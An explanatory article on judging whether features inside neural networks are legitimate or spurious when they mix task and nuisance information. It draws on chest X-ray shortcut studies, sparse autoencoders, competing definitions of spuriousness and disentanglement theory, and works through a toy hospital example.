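# Telling legitimate from spurious features inside neural networks when most features mix both

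## Learned features, labels and nuisance factors

A neural network turns an input, such as an X-ray image, into a prediction by computing many intermediate quantities, which researchers call features. Training, rather than a person, determines what each feature measures, by adjusting the network's numerical weights until its predictions match the examples. A legitimate feature carries information the task is about. A spurious feature helps predict the right answer only because of some circumstance of data collection, such as which machine took the image. People who audit networks would like to label every feature as legitimate or spurious, but many features respond to both kinds of information.

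In a much-cited study of pneumonia detection, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The researchers trained a network on Mount Sinai and NIH images together and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. But it was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so much of the 0.931 came from ranking one hospital's patients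 above the other's. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the network could usually identify the hospital without it. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

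To see whether a pneumonia network would exploit such clues, the researchers built sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network scored 0.739 on its own two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on its own hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is much too wide to be chance.

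Pneumonia here is the label Y, which the model is meant to predict. The hospital is a nuisance factor Z, a property of the data that should not drive the prediction.

### From activations to sparse autoencoders

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers called the activation vector, and a neuron is one position in that list. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, describe the usual structure of an image classifier. A long stack of layers, the backbone, turns the scan into a final activation vector, which has 1,024 entries in the type of network they studied. A last layer, the prediction layer, then multiplies each entry by a weight and adds the results to get a score for the disease.

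Single neurons often make poor features because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore also look at directions. A direction is a vector v with one weight per neuron, and its value on an input is the weighted sum x · v of the activations x. A single neuron is a direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the rest.

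If an auditor already knows what to look for, a probe will find a suitable direction. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the frozen network's activations to predict a named property, such as whether a portable scanner took the image. The need for labelled examples of that property is a real limitation, since nobody at Mount Sinai had a list of the image properties that might reveal which hospital an image came from.

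A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second, small network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few active units from a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the value of unit i is

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)ᵢ

The calculation starts by subtracting a fixed offset b_d from the activation vector x. The matrix W_e has one row per unit, and multiplying by it gives each unit a raw score for how well x matches that unit's row. The bias b_e then shifts each score, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. If a unit's raw score is 2.3 and its bias is −0.8, the unit takes the value 1.5. If the raw score is only 0.5, the sum is −0.3 and the unit stays silent. A decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as

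x ≈ b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction in activation space that belongs to unit i. Training pushes down the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the fᵢ(x), and the penalty is what keeps most units at zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 units this way.

They called the units features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, prefer "latents", because researchers have yet to establish whether the units match the network's own features. This caution matters for auditing because neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty includes Y or Z, so training does not push the latents to separate disease from scanner. Below, "feature" covers neurons, directions and latents, and "latent" means a unit of a sparse autoencoder.

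### Why auditors want a verdict on each feature

An overall accuracy figure would not have revealed the problem at Mount Sinai, because 0.931 looked excellent. Testing at an outside hospital shows that something is wrong, but not what to change. Judging whether each feature is legitimate or spurious identifies specific features to act on.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied this to pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The team deliberately built the worst case, a training set of 1,152 images in which every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. They sorted test patients into four groups by whether they had the disease and whether they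 had a drain. A classifier trained in the ordinary way was right on only 33.3% of its worst group, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data.

To find the shortcut, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 latents on the activations of a chest X-ray model and kept the 120 latents that best separated sick from healthy patients. A language model then scored each latent from 0 to 10 for how spurious it looked, without seeing any drain labels. Thirty-eight latents scored 8 or more. Some of these responded to drains, and others to heart-monitor leads, the word "portable" burned into the top of the image, or the black strip along its lower edge. When the researchers penalised the classifier for relying on directions built from these latents, it matched or beat the balanced reference in several configurations. Each test group held only 25 patients, so one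 patient changes a group's result by four percentage points. Any lead over the reference should therefore be read with some caution, though the improvement over 33.3% is still large.

The number of latents is another reason to want a procedure. Testing each of an autoencoder's 32,768 latents against a label at the usual 5% significance level would yield about 1,600 apparent hits even if none were related to the label. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) examined film-review sentiment using the 512 most active latents in an autoencoder of that size from a small language model. A statistical procedure meant to keep false discoveries to about 10% selected 129 of them. Such a procedure deals with coincidence but does not solve the pneumonia problem. The link between hospital and disease at Mount Sinai and NIH was not due to chance, and a latent that tracks a nuisance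 factor can pass a test for real association with the label.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) presents human labels for 5,000 pairs of an image class and a neuron. Five paid workers judged whether the neuron in each pair highlighted the main object, a separate object or the background. If a majority chose the main object, the neuron counted as "core" for that class, and otherwise as "spurious". This gave 4,370 core pairs and 630 spurious ones. One neuron that seems to detect mountains was labelled spurious for the classes Alpine ibex, ski and marmot, but core for mountain, valley and volcano. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task. The workers had no option for a neuron that responds to both the object and the background.

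### A running example

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays. Y is 1 if the patient has the disease, and Z is 1 if the image came from a portable scanner. Staff use portable scanners for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so Y and Z are correlated. This also happens in real hospitals. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, and Zech and colleagues warned that a pneumonia network could learn to treat a portable scan as a sign of disease.

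Now suppose the network contains three features, each either on (1) or off (0). Feature A fires when the patient has the disease, feature B when the scanner is portable, and feature C only when both are true. Feature C might, for example, detect a hazy lung in the particular contrast that portable machines produce.

| Patients | X-rays | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, portable (Y=1, Z=1) | 400 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
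| Disease, fixed (Y=1, Z=0) | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No disease, portable (Y=0, Z=1) | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No disease, fixed (Y=0, Z=0) | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For two quantities that take only the values 0 and 1, the correlation is

r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of images on which each equals 1, and p₁₂ is the share on which both do. Half the patients have the disease, half the images are portable, and 40% are both. The correlation between Y and Z is therefore (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.6. Since all of it comes from which patients end up on which machine, a different admissions policy would give a different number.

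Feature A is identical to Y, so its correlation is 1.00 with Y and 0.60 with Z. Feature B is identical to Z, so its correlation is 1.00 with Z and 0.60 with Y. Feature C fires on 40% of images, always with Y=1, so its correlation with Y is (0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5) / √(0.24 × 0.25) = 0.2 / 0.245, or 0.82. The same calculation gives 0.82 for Z.

| Feature | Correlation with disease (Y) | Correlation with portable scanner (Z) |
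|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Feature A makes no mistakes and is insensitive to the scanner, but it correlates with the nuisance factor Z at 0.60, as would any feature that tracked the disease perfectly in this hospital. An auditor who discarded every feature that correlated with Z above 0.5 would lose A, B and C, while one who kept every feature that correlated with Y above 0.5 would keep all three. To tell A from B, the auditor has to compare patients who share a disease status or a scanner type.

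Feature C is a mixed feature, and its two correlations are equal, so we can't tell from them whether it is a disease detector that also responds to the scanner or a scanner detector that also responds to the disease. Real features are more complicated because they take graded values and respond to more than two things.

### What a feature encodes, whether the model uses it, and whether it ought to

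Suppose the network's prediction layer puts all its weight on A and none on B or C. A probe on the activations would still recover the scanner type, Z, perfectly because B encodes it, even though the network doesn't use Z to make its prediction.

People often confuse encoding a feature with using it. In the pneumonia case, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify hospitals, and its near-perfect accuracy shows that the images carry that information. The evidence that the pneumonia network used the information is less direct. It comes from the inflated score on pooled data and the experiment with lopsided pneumonia rates. Singla and colleagues, in retelling the case, mistakenly attribute the learned ability to identify hospitals to the pneumonia network.

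Glocker and colleagues explain the gap between encoding and use with an example of coloured shapes. The network has two features, x₁ and x₂, and colour depends on their sum while shape depends on their difference. A network that sorts by colour needs both features. A probe trained to detect shape from the same two features will work perfectly, because it can combine them with different weights, even though the network did not use shape to sort by colour. Glocker and colleagues compare a probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. On this view, a failed probe would show that the model does not use a property, while a successful probe would be only weak evidence that it does. The inference from a failed probe also requires that the probe can read the form in which the network stores the information. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a linear probe does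 poorly on a property that a nonlinear probe recovers almost completely.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 chest X-rays to measure how strongly a network encodes patient attributes and how much a classifier uses them. They trained a probe for each of 24 attributes. They also subtracted from the activations the part that a linear regression could predict from the attribute, retrained a classifier for findings such as fluid in the lungs, and recorded how far its AUC fell. Probes predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Probes predicted heart failure less well, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.018, the largest drop of all 24. The strength of the association between attribute and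 finding among these patients explained about half the variation in the drops, and adding the strength of the network's encoding explained almost no more. The subtraction removes only linear information, and a more flexible probe could still predict sex from what remained, so these figures concern what a linear classifier uses, and a network with further layers might use more.

Whether the model ought to use a feature is a separate question. Shi and colleagues set out six levels of claim about a feature, from its being present in the activations, through its causing changes in behaviour, to its explaining the network's computation. None of these levels addresses whether the model should use the feature. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés, which may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. Nearly everyone agrees on that rule,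 but heart failure is a harder case. It often enlarges the heart and puts fluid in the lungs, so it is arguably part of the task for a model that looks for lung fluid, and a radiologist might be glad that the model picks up on it. Someone has to decide what the task includes before any measurement can be evidence for or against using the feature.

In the invented hospital, the scanner is a nuisance factor by stipulation, but feature C is still hard to classify. A model that relied on C alone would be right on 900 of the 1,000 X-rays, with no false alarms, but it would miss all 100 sick patients imaged on a fixed machine.

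## What it means for a feature to be spurious

Feature C, which fires only for sick patients on portable scanners, is hard to classify partly because researchers don't agree on what "spurious" means. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the correlation comes from chance or from a third variable that drives both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 relied on causality to explain the term. The statistical meaning is also a poor guide to which correlations a model should use. As Bell and Wang point out, the phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night. The correlation between the two is therefore spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable enough to predict the tides fairly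 well from moonlight.

Many researchers instead define spurious features by the model's purpose. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formalises this idea. Somebody first lists the input features that are relevant to the intended task, and any correlation between the label and a feature not on the list is then spurious. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious, like the one between chest drains and collapsed lungs in the training set that Fel and colleagues built. A correlation that also exists outside the dataset can be spurious too. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, but a model that is supposed to recognise birds by their bodies shouldn't rely on the background.

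Under this definition, A is legitimate and B is spurious for a model that detects disease, and the reverse is true for a model that identifies which scanner took the image. The definition doesn't settle whether C is legitimate, because C combines a hazy lung, which is relevant to the disease, with the contrast of a portable machine, which isn't. Somebody has to decide whether that combination belongs on the list.

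### What would change if the scanner changed

A causal definition replaces the list with a thought experiment in which someone changes the nuisance factor and leaves everything else alone. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X(z) for the input we would have seen if the nuisance factor Z had taken the value z. Counterfactual invariance means that f, the model's prediction, stays the same whichever value Z takes:

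f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for every pair of values z and z′, apart from cases with zero probability. In the invented hospital, this amounts to scanning every patient on both machines and comparing the model's two answers. A model that uses only A gives the same answer both times. A model that uses only B changes its answer for all 1,000 patients. A model that uses only C changes its answer for the 500 patients with the disease and for none of the others.

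To explain why trained models fail this test, Veitch and colleagues divide the input into parts according to what causes what. With X-rays, the direction of causation depends on where the label came from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. It could not have changed a biopsy result, so in that case the disease is the cause and the image is the effect. If the label is a radiologist's judgement from looking at the image, an edit could have changed it, so the image is the cause. Labels taken from radiology reports can be harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

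In the running example, Y is the disease itself, so the disease influences the image, as does the scanner. A measures the part of the image that depends on the disease but not the scanner, and B measures the part that depends on the scanner but not the disease. C belongs to the remaining part, which depends on both.

A model can exploit B only because Y and Z are associated. Veitch and colleagues describe two ways this can happen without either causing the other. One is confounding, where a third factor influences both. For instance, general frailty might make people prone to the disease and also keep them in bed, where staff use portable machines. The other is selection. Suppose a dataset of film reviews includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict rating within the dataset even if it doesn't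 in general.

The part of the input tied to both Y and Z creates a further dependence. In one example from Veitch and colleagues, the task is to predict whether shoppers will find a product review helpful, and the nuisance factor is the review's sentiment. A very enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which really is more helpful. They don't say whether a model should use this link, and call that decision a "problem-specific judgement" that each analyst has to make.

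They do define one case in which the judgement is easy. Writing X* for the part of the input that Z does not influence, the association between Y and Z is purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | X*, Z

which means that once we know X* and Z, the rest of the input tells us nothing more about the label. The hospital meets this condition because A already reveals exactly who is sick, so a model loses nothing by ignoring C.

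Now suppose the image shows no sign of the disease that is independent of the scanner, so the network has B and C but not A. Among patients on portable machines, C still separates the sick from the healthy, and the association is no longer purely spurious. A counterfactually invariant model could use neither feature, so it would have to give every patient the same answer and would be right for 500 of the 1,000. A model that used C alone would be right for 900.

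C's advantage doesn't depend on this hospital's admissions policy either. C would be right for 750 patients if scanner type had nothing to do with disease, and still for 600 if only 100 of the 500 sick patients were on portable machines. Veitch and colleagues prove more generally that the invariant predictor leaves out the mixed part of the input "even when this information is useful in every domain". So requiring counterfactual invariance is reasonable when a clean feature like A is available, but otherwise it can discard useful information.

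If the disease makes patients too ill to leave their beds, it causes the portable scan much as it causes the hazy lung. A and B are then both effects of the disease, and neither confounding nor selection explains the link between Y and Z. We might still want to ban B, but we couldn't justify that by saying B has no causal connection to the disease.

### Necessary features and sufficient features

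Researchers who work on language have a similar problem with words like "not". In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Sentences containing "not" are often contradictions, and models learn to rely on the word too heavily, but nobody could do the task while ignoring it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate such words from truly irrelevant ones with two quantities, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS):

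PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y )

Here Xᵢ is the feature, X₋ᵢ is the rest of the input, and Y(…) is the label the example would have had after the edit in brackets. PN is the probability that the label changes when we take an example with both the feature and the label and replace the feature with something else that fits. PS is the probability that the label appears when we insert the feature into an example that has neither. Both depend on the surrounding text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts, then define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS.

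In a film review, the word "Titanic" has a PN and a PS of about zero, since adding or removing a film's name doesn't usually change whether the review is favourable. But if one sentence states that a sum grows over time and the next that it "will not grow", deleting "not" removes the contradiction, so the PN of "not" is high. Its PS is low because adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence usually doesn't make it contradict the one before. Both words are spurious by this definition, but a good model should ignore "Titanic" and has to use "not". Joshi and colleagues found that standard remedies, such as rebalancing the data or erasing the feature, work less well on words like "not".

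They admit that their definition may be too strict. A feature has zero spuriousness only if it is sufficient in every context, and in language the surrounding text can qualify nearly anything. They suggest treating a feature as non-spurious in practice if its PS is high, which requires choosing a threshold.

It is also hard to test whether a model treats a feature as sufficient. Joshi and colleagues looked at pairs of sentences that share most of their words, which often leads models to conclude that the second sentence follows from the first. On pairs where it doesn't follow, the model RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time on one test set and 93.6% on another. The harder set contained constructions that were rare in the training data, such as certain passives, so some of the errors may have had little to do with shared words.

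These formulas only make sense if the image determines the label, so in the hospital example we can take Y to be the judgement of a radiologist who looks at the image and is never fooled by the scanner. Then A has a PN and a PS of 1, and B, like "Titanic", has zero for both. If Y were the disease itself, PN and PS would be zero for all three features, and even A would be completely spurious, because editing an X-ray can't make anyone sick or well.

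C has a PS of 1 because the radiologist would report the disease if we drew a hazy lung in portable-style contrast into a healthy patient's X-ray. Its PN depends on how we switch C off. Erasing the haze changes the radiologist's judgement, but keeping the haze and redrawing the image in the contrast of a fixed machine does not. The formulas are meant to remove this ambiguity by holding the rest of the input fixed, but C cannot change unless A or B does.

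Other researchers have adapted these ideas to features inside networks, but they disagree about which quantity matters. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, measure the non-spuriousness of a learned representation by its PS and use PN for a separate property, efficiency. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies directions that probes find in a network, calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. By that standard "not" is legitimate, although Joshi and colleagues count it as spurious. Conversely, C can count as spurious, because it is sufficient for the radiologist's judgement but not necessary if we only redraw the contrast.

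### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a more radical position. They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. With two equally common labels, their ideal dataset satisfies

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

for every word xᵢ. Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually appears in favourable reviews, but any competent speaker knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would read the rest before deciding. On their view, the correlation reflects how reviewers tend to choose their words and shows little about whether a machine understands them. They also concede that if the goal is just to classify reviews accurately, using the correlation helps. So their definition depends on the purpose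 of the model as well, even though it looks purely statistical.

Gardner and colleagues also describe how such correlations could get into a dataset. A writer might draw examples from an ideal, balanced source but, whenever an example contains "amazing" and has a negative label, discard it with probability r and draw again. The share of examples containing "amazing" that are positive is then 1/(2 − r), or two thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way won't bring this share back to a half.

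To detect these deviations, they use the statistic

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the observed share of one label among the n examples that contain the word, and p₀ is the share expected in an ideal dataset. When they tested all 28,000 words in a well-known collection of sentence pairs, a very large number deviated, including words as ordinary as "for" and "to". Models trained on the collection had picked up the pattern. Given a single word as input, a model assigned the associated label a probability that was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with a large z than for words with a small one.

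In the hospital, A fires for 500 patients, all of them sick, which gives z = 0.5 / √(0.25/500), or 22.4. C gives 20.0 and B gives 13.4. All three are far beyond any usual cut-off, and A, the perfect disease detector, looks worst because it has the highest score. The example is a little unfair to Gardner and colleagues, because they restrict their claim to language and to simple inputs such as words, and admit that what counts as simple is somewhat arbitrary. But it does mean that their rule can't be carried over to features deep inside a network. A latent that fires on negated praise, such as "hardly amazing", has already combined several words, and there is nothing suspicious about it predicting a bad review.

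Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the rule doesn't distinguish words that affect the label from words that merely accompany it. He uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews, in which each sentence names a food and then gives an opinion of it. A number α sets how strongly the food and the opinion go together. Favourable sentences about pizza and unfavourable ones about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the two other combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, the four probabilities are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, the same as the shares of patients in the invented hospital, with pizza in place of the portable scanner. The word "pizza" then predicts a favourable opinion 80% of the time, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the opinion.

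Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose half of the favourable sentences are like "was delicious" and half like "wasn't disappointing", while the unfavourable ones are split equally between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" appears equally often in favourable and unfavourable sentences, and so does "wasn't". Neither word on its own predicts the opinion, so both pass Gardner and colleagues' test, even though changing either reverses the sentence's meaning.

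This happens only if the balance is exact, and Eisenstein points out that a richer grammar would need many more such coincidences. Nearly every word in a real dataset will therefore be correlated with the label to some extent. He concludes that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious in the causal sense, and that finding the correlations worth worrying about takes knowledge of the subject. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) take a compatible practical view in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, arguing that too little rebalancing leaves spurious correlations in the data, while too much removes meaningful information.

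For auditing a network, Eisenstein's position seems stronger, because an auditor needs to treat "pizza" and "delicious" differently and Gardner and colleagues' rule doesn't allow it. He acknowledges that his own approach also has a gap. Many researchers would like a model to learn that "delicious" is favourable without learning that "wasn't" is unfavourable, but changing either word can change the label, so interventions give no reason to prefer one association to the other.

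### Useful in training but not in deployment

Many engineers worry that a model will stop working in deployment. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) bases its definition on this concern. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must give information about the label beyond what the core part gives, but in deployment it must add none.

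In their own, unusually clear example, they trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale unevenly without reordering the values doesn't affect which one wins, but it changes many of the statistics the model used as input. The model's R², the share of variation in the outcome that it explained, was 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to statistics that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both. Much of the 0.85 therefore came from information that had no bearing on the algorithms' behaviour.

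For B to count as spurious under this definition, A must be imperfect. If A were always right, B could add nothing even in training, so it would not count as spurious even for a model that relied on it entirely. Suppose instead that A is right for 90% of patients, whether they are sick or healthy and whichever scanner was used. When A fires in the original hospital, the patient is sick 97% of the time if the scanner was portable and 69% of the time if it was fixed, so B adds a good deal of information. In a second hospital, where scanner type is unrelated to disease, the patient is sick 90% of the time with either scanner, so B adds nothing. B is therefore spurious for a model that will move to the second hospital, but not for one that will stay in the first.

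C still fires only for sick patients in the second hospital, where it raises the 90% to certainty, so it isn't spurious there. In a third hospital with no portable scanners, C would never fire, so it would carry no information and would be spurious. The definition can give a clear answer only once someone has specified where the model will be used.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) notes that the field still has no unified definition and proposes one based on the model's mistakes. To compare B with A, its method would use pairs of patients who differ in one feature but not the other. A model that relies on B will give different answers for two healthy patients on different scanners, and the same answer for a sick patient and a healthy one on the same scanner. The paper uses such errors to compute a shortcut bias between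 0 and 1. A model that uses only B gets the maximum of 1, but so does a model that uses only C, even though C is right for 900 patients and B for 800. The measure uses only pairs on which the two features disagree, so it doesn't account for how often C and A agree.

### Harm, human judgement and who decides

Bell and Wang sorted their 287 papers by the reasons given for objecting to a correlation. The most common reason was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data (44%). Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it causes harm (28%) and that a human wouldn't use it (18%). Many papers gave more than one reason. All four objections could apply to the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied, but they call for different responses. A researcher worried about generalisation would test the network at more hospitals, while one who objected that a human wouldn't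 use the correlation would compare the network's reasoning with a doctor's.

Bell and Wang find each objection underspecified. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so requiring correlations to generalise means little until someone says which datasets matter. Requiring models to reason like humans assumes that we know how humans do the task, and it is hard to reconcile with the hope that medical AI will outperform doctors.

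Judging a feature by the harm it causes can also give a different answer from judging it by causality or stability. Minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so the correlation between mentions of those groups and toxic language is real and stable. But a moderation system that uses this correlation will flag harmless posts in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian.

In the hospital, a model that used only B would miss the 100 sick patients on fixed machines and raise false alarms for the 100 healthy patients on portable ones. A model that used only C would miss the same sick patients, so someone who objects to missed diagnoses would reject both.

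| Definition of a legitimate feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list of features relevant to the disease | Legitimate | Spurious | Someone must decide |
| Unaffected by a change of scanner | Legitimate | Spurious | Spurious |
| Sufficient for the radiologist's judgement | Legitimate | Spurious | Legitimate |
| Necessary for the radiologist's judgement | Legitimate | Spurious | Depends on the edit |
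| Not correlated with the label on its own | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| Still informative where scanner and disease are unrelated (A 90% accurate) | Legitimate | Spurious | Legitimate |
| Misses no group of sick patients if used alone | Legitimate | Spurious | Spurious |

Apart from the rule that Gardner and colleagues intended for language, the definitions are consistent on A and B but differ on C. More data from the hospital wouldn't settle whether C is spurious, because we already know exactly when C fires.

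In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) study what makes people prefer one joke, story or piece of code to another, and they need to separate signs of quality from accidents of how they collected the data. They argue that identifying spurious features in general takes more than a complete causal graph. The graph would show every path from a feature to the label, but calling one of those paths illegitimate takes an argument about what the label is supposed to measure. If longer stories get more votes, for example, someone has to decide whether readers value length or whether the link between length and votes is an artefact of the sample.

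Their audit separates this decision from the measurements. A set of tests first checks whether a feature's association with the label disappears when a suspect factor is held fixed, and records the assumption behind each result. A language model then makes the final decision and cites the test results, so that others can see its reasons and challenge them. To test this procedure, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and wrote a criterion that disguised the mark as a point of comic craft. The language model correctly judged this criterion spurious and was also right about the other eight in the trial. But the researchers knew the correct answers in advance because they had planted the mark themselves, whereas nobody has a known correct answer to check against when deciding whether length is part of a good story.

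## Why learned features mix task and nuisance information

Auditing would be easier if training produced only features like A and B, each tied to one property of the X-ray. Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one underlying factor of the image, such as lung haze or the machine's contrast, changes only one number in the network. Many researchers hoped algorithms could find disentangled representations from unlabelled data alone.

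Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose two or more independent factors produce the data, so that their joint density is

p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d)

Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and yet

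∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j

almost everywhere. In other words, changing any one of the original factors changes all of the new ones.

The proof rests on a rotation. Let h be the haze in the lung and c the contrast of the machine, and suppose they are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u = (h + c)/√2 and v = (c − h)/√2

Both u and v have variance 1, and their covariance is zero. Because they are jointly normal, they are also independent, so they have the same joint distribution as h and c. We can recover the original factors as h = (u − v)/√2 and c = (u + v)/√2, so any image made from h and c could also have been made from u and v. An algorithm given only the images therefore can't determine which pair is the real one, and features that match one pair mix the other. For factors that aren't normal, the proof converts each one to its percentile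 and then to a normal variable, rotates, and converts back. More images don't help, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, because both pairs produce the same distribution of images.

The theorem covers continuous factors, so it doesn't apply directly to the yes-or-no Y and Z of the invented hospital. It also concerns arbitrary data, and real images may have structure that favours the right answer. To look for signs of such structure, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, mostly simple pictures of shapes and toys. The method explained only 37% of the variation in how disentangled the results were. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Without labels, the researchers also had no reliable way to pick out the good runs. Settings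 that had worked on one dataset did at least as well as randomly chosen settings on another in only 59.3% of trials.

A sparse autoencoder also trains without labels, but it assumes that only a few features are active at once, so what it separates depends on how well that assumption fits the network. An ordinary classifier trains on labels for the disease, but usually has none for the scanner.

### Correlated factors

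A description that mixes factors fits the data as well as one that separates them when the factors are independent, and can fit better when they are correlated. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) give the example of foot length and body height in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. People can imagine a tall person with small feet, but a system trained on ordinary photographs may store both properties as a single "size".

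Träuble and colleagues studied variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers, or codes, and rebuild the image from them. Training treats the codes as independent. If the true factors behind the images are correlated, codes that matched them one to one would imply combinations of factors that rarely occur in the data, and the model would fit worse. They proved that if the factors are correlated and a smooth, reversible map links them to the codes, the model can match the true distribution of images only if its codes are entangled, meaning that they mix factors.

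Suppose haze and contrast have a correlation of 0.6, like disease and scanner in the hospital. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, so a model could use

u = (h + c)/√3.2 and v = (c − h)/√0.8

as its independent codes. Then u has a correlation of 0.89 with haze and 0.89 with contrast, while v has correlations of −0.45 and 0.45. But the model could also keep h unchanged and use (c − 0.6h)/0.8 as its other code, which is independent of h. The result therefore guarantees that at least one code is mixed, not that every code is.

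The researchers usually saw the sum-and-difference pattern when correlations were strong. They trained 2,880 models on images in which they controlled the correlation between one pair of factors, then scored how hard it was to separate the two factors in the codes, with higher scores meaning harder. For the size and viewing angle of a three-dimensional object, the score was 0.08 with no correlation, 0.13 with a weak one and 0.38 with the strongest. The typical score for the other pairs of factors in the same images stayed at about 0.09. The rise was much smaller on two other datasets, from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. This kind of mixing is thus concentrated in the correlated factors, which is a problem for auditors because those are the factors they care about.

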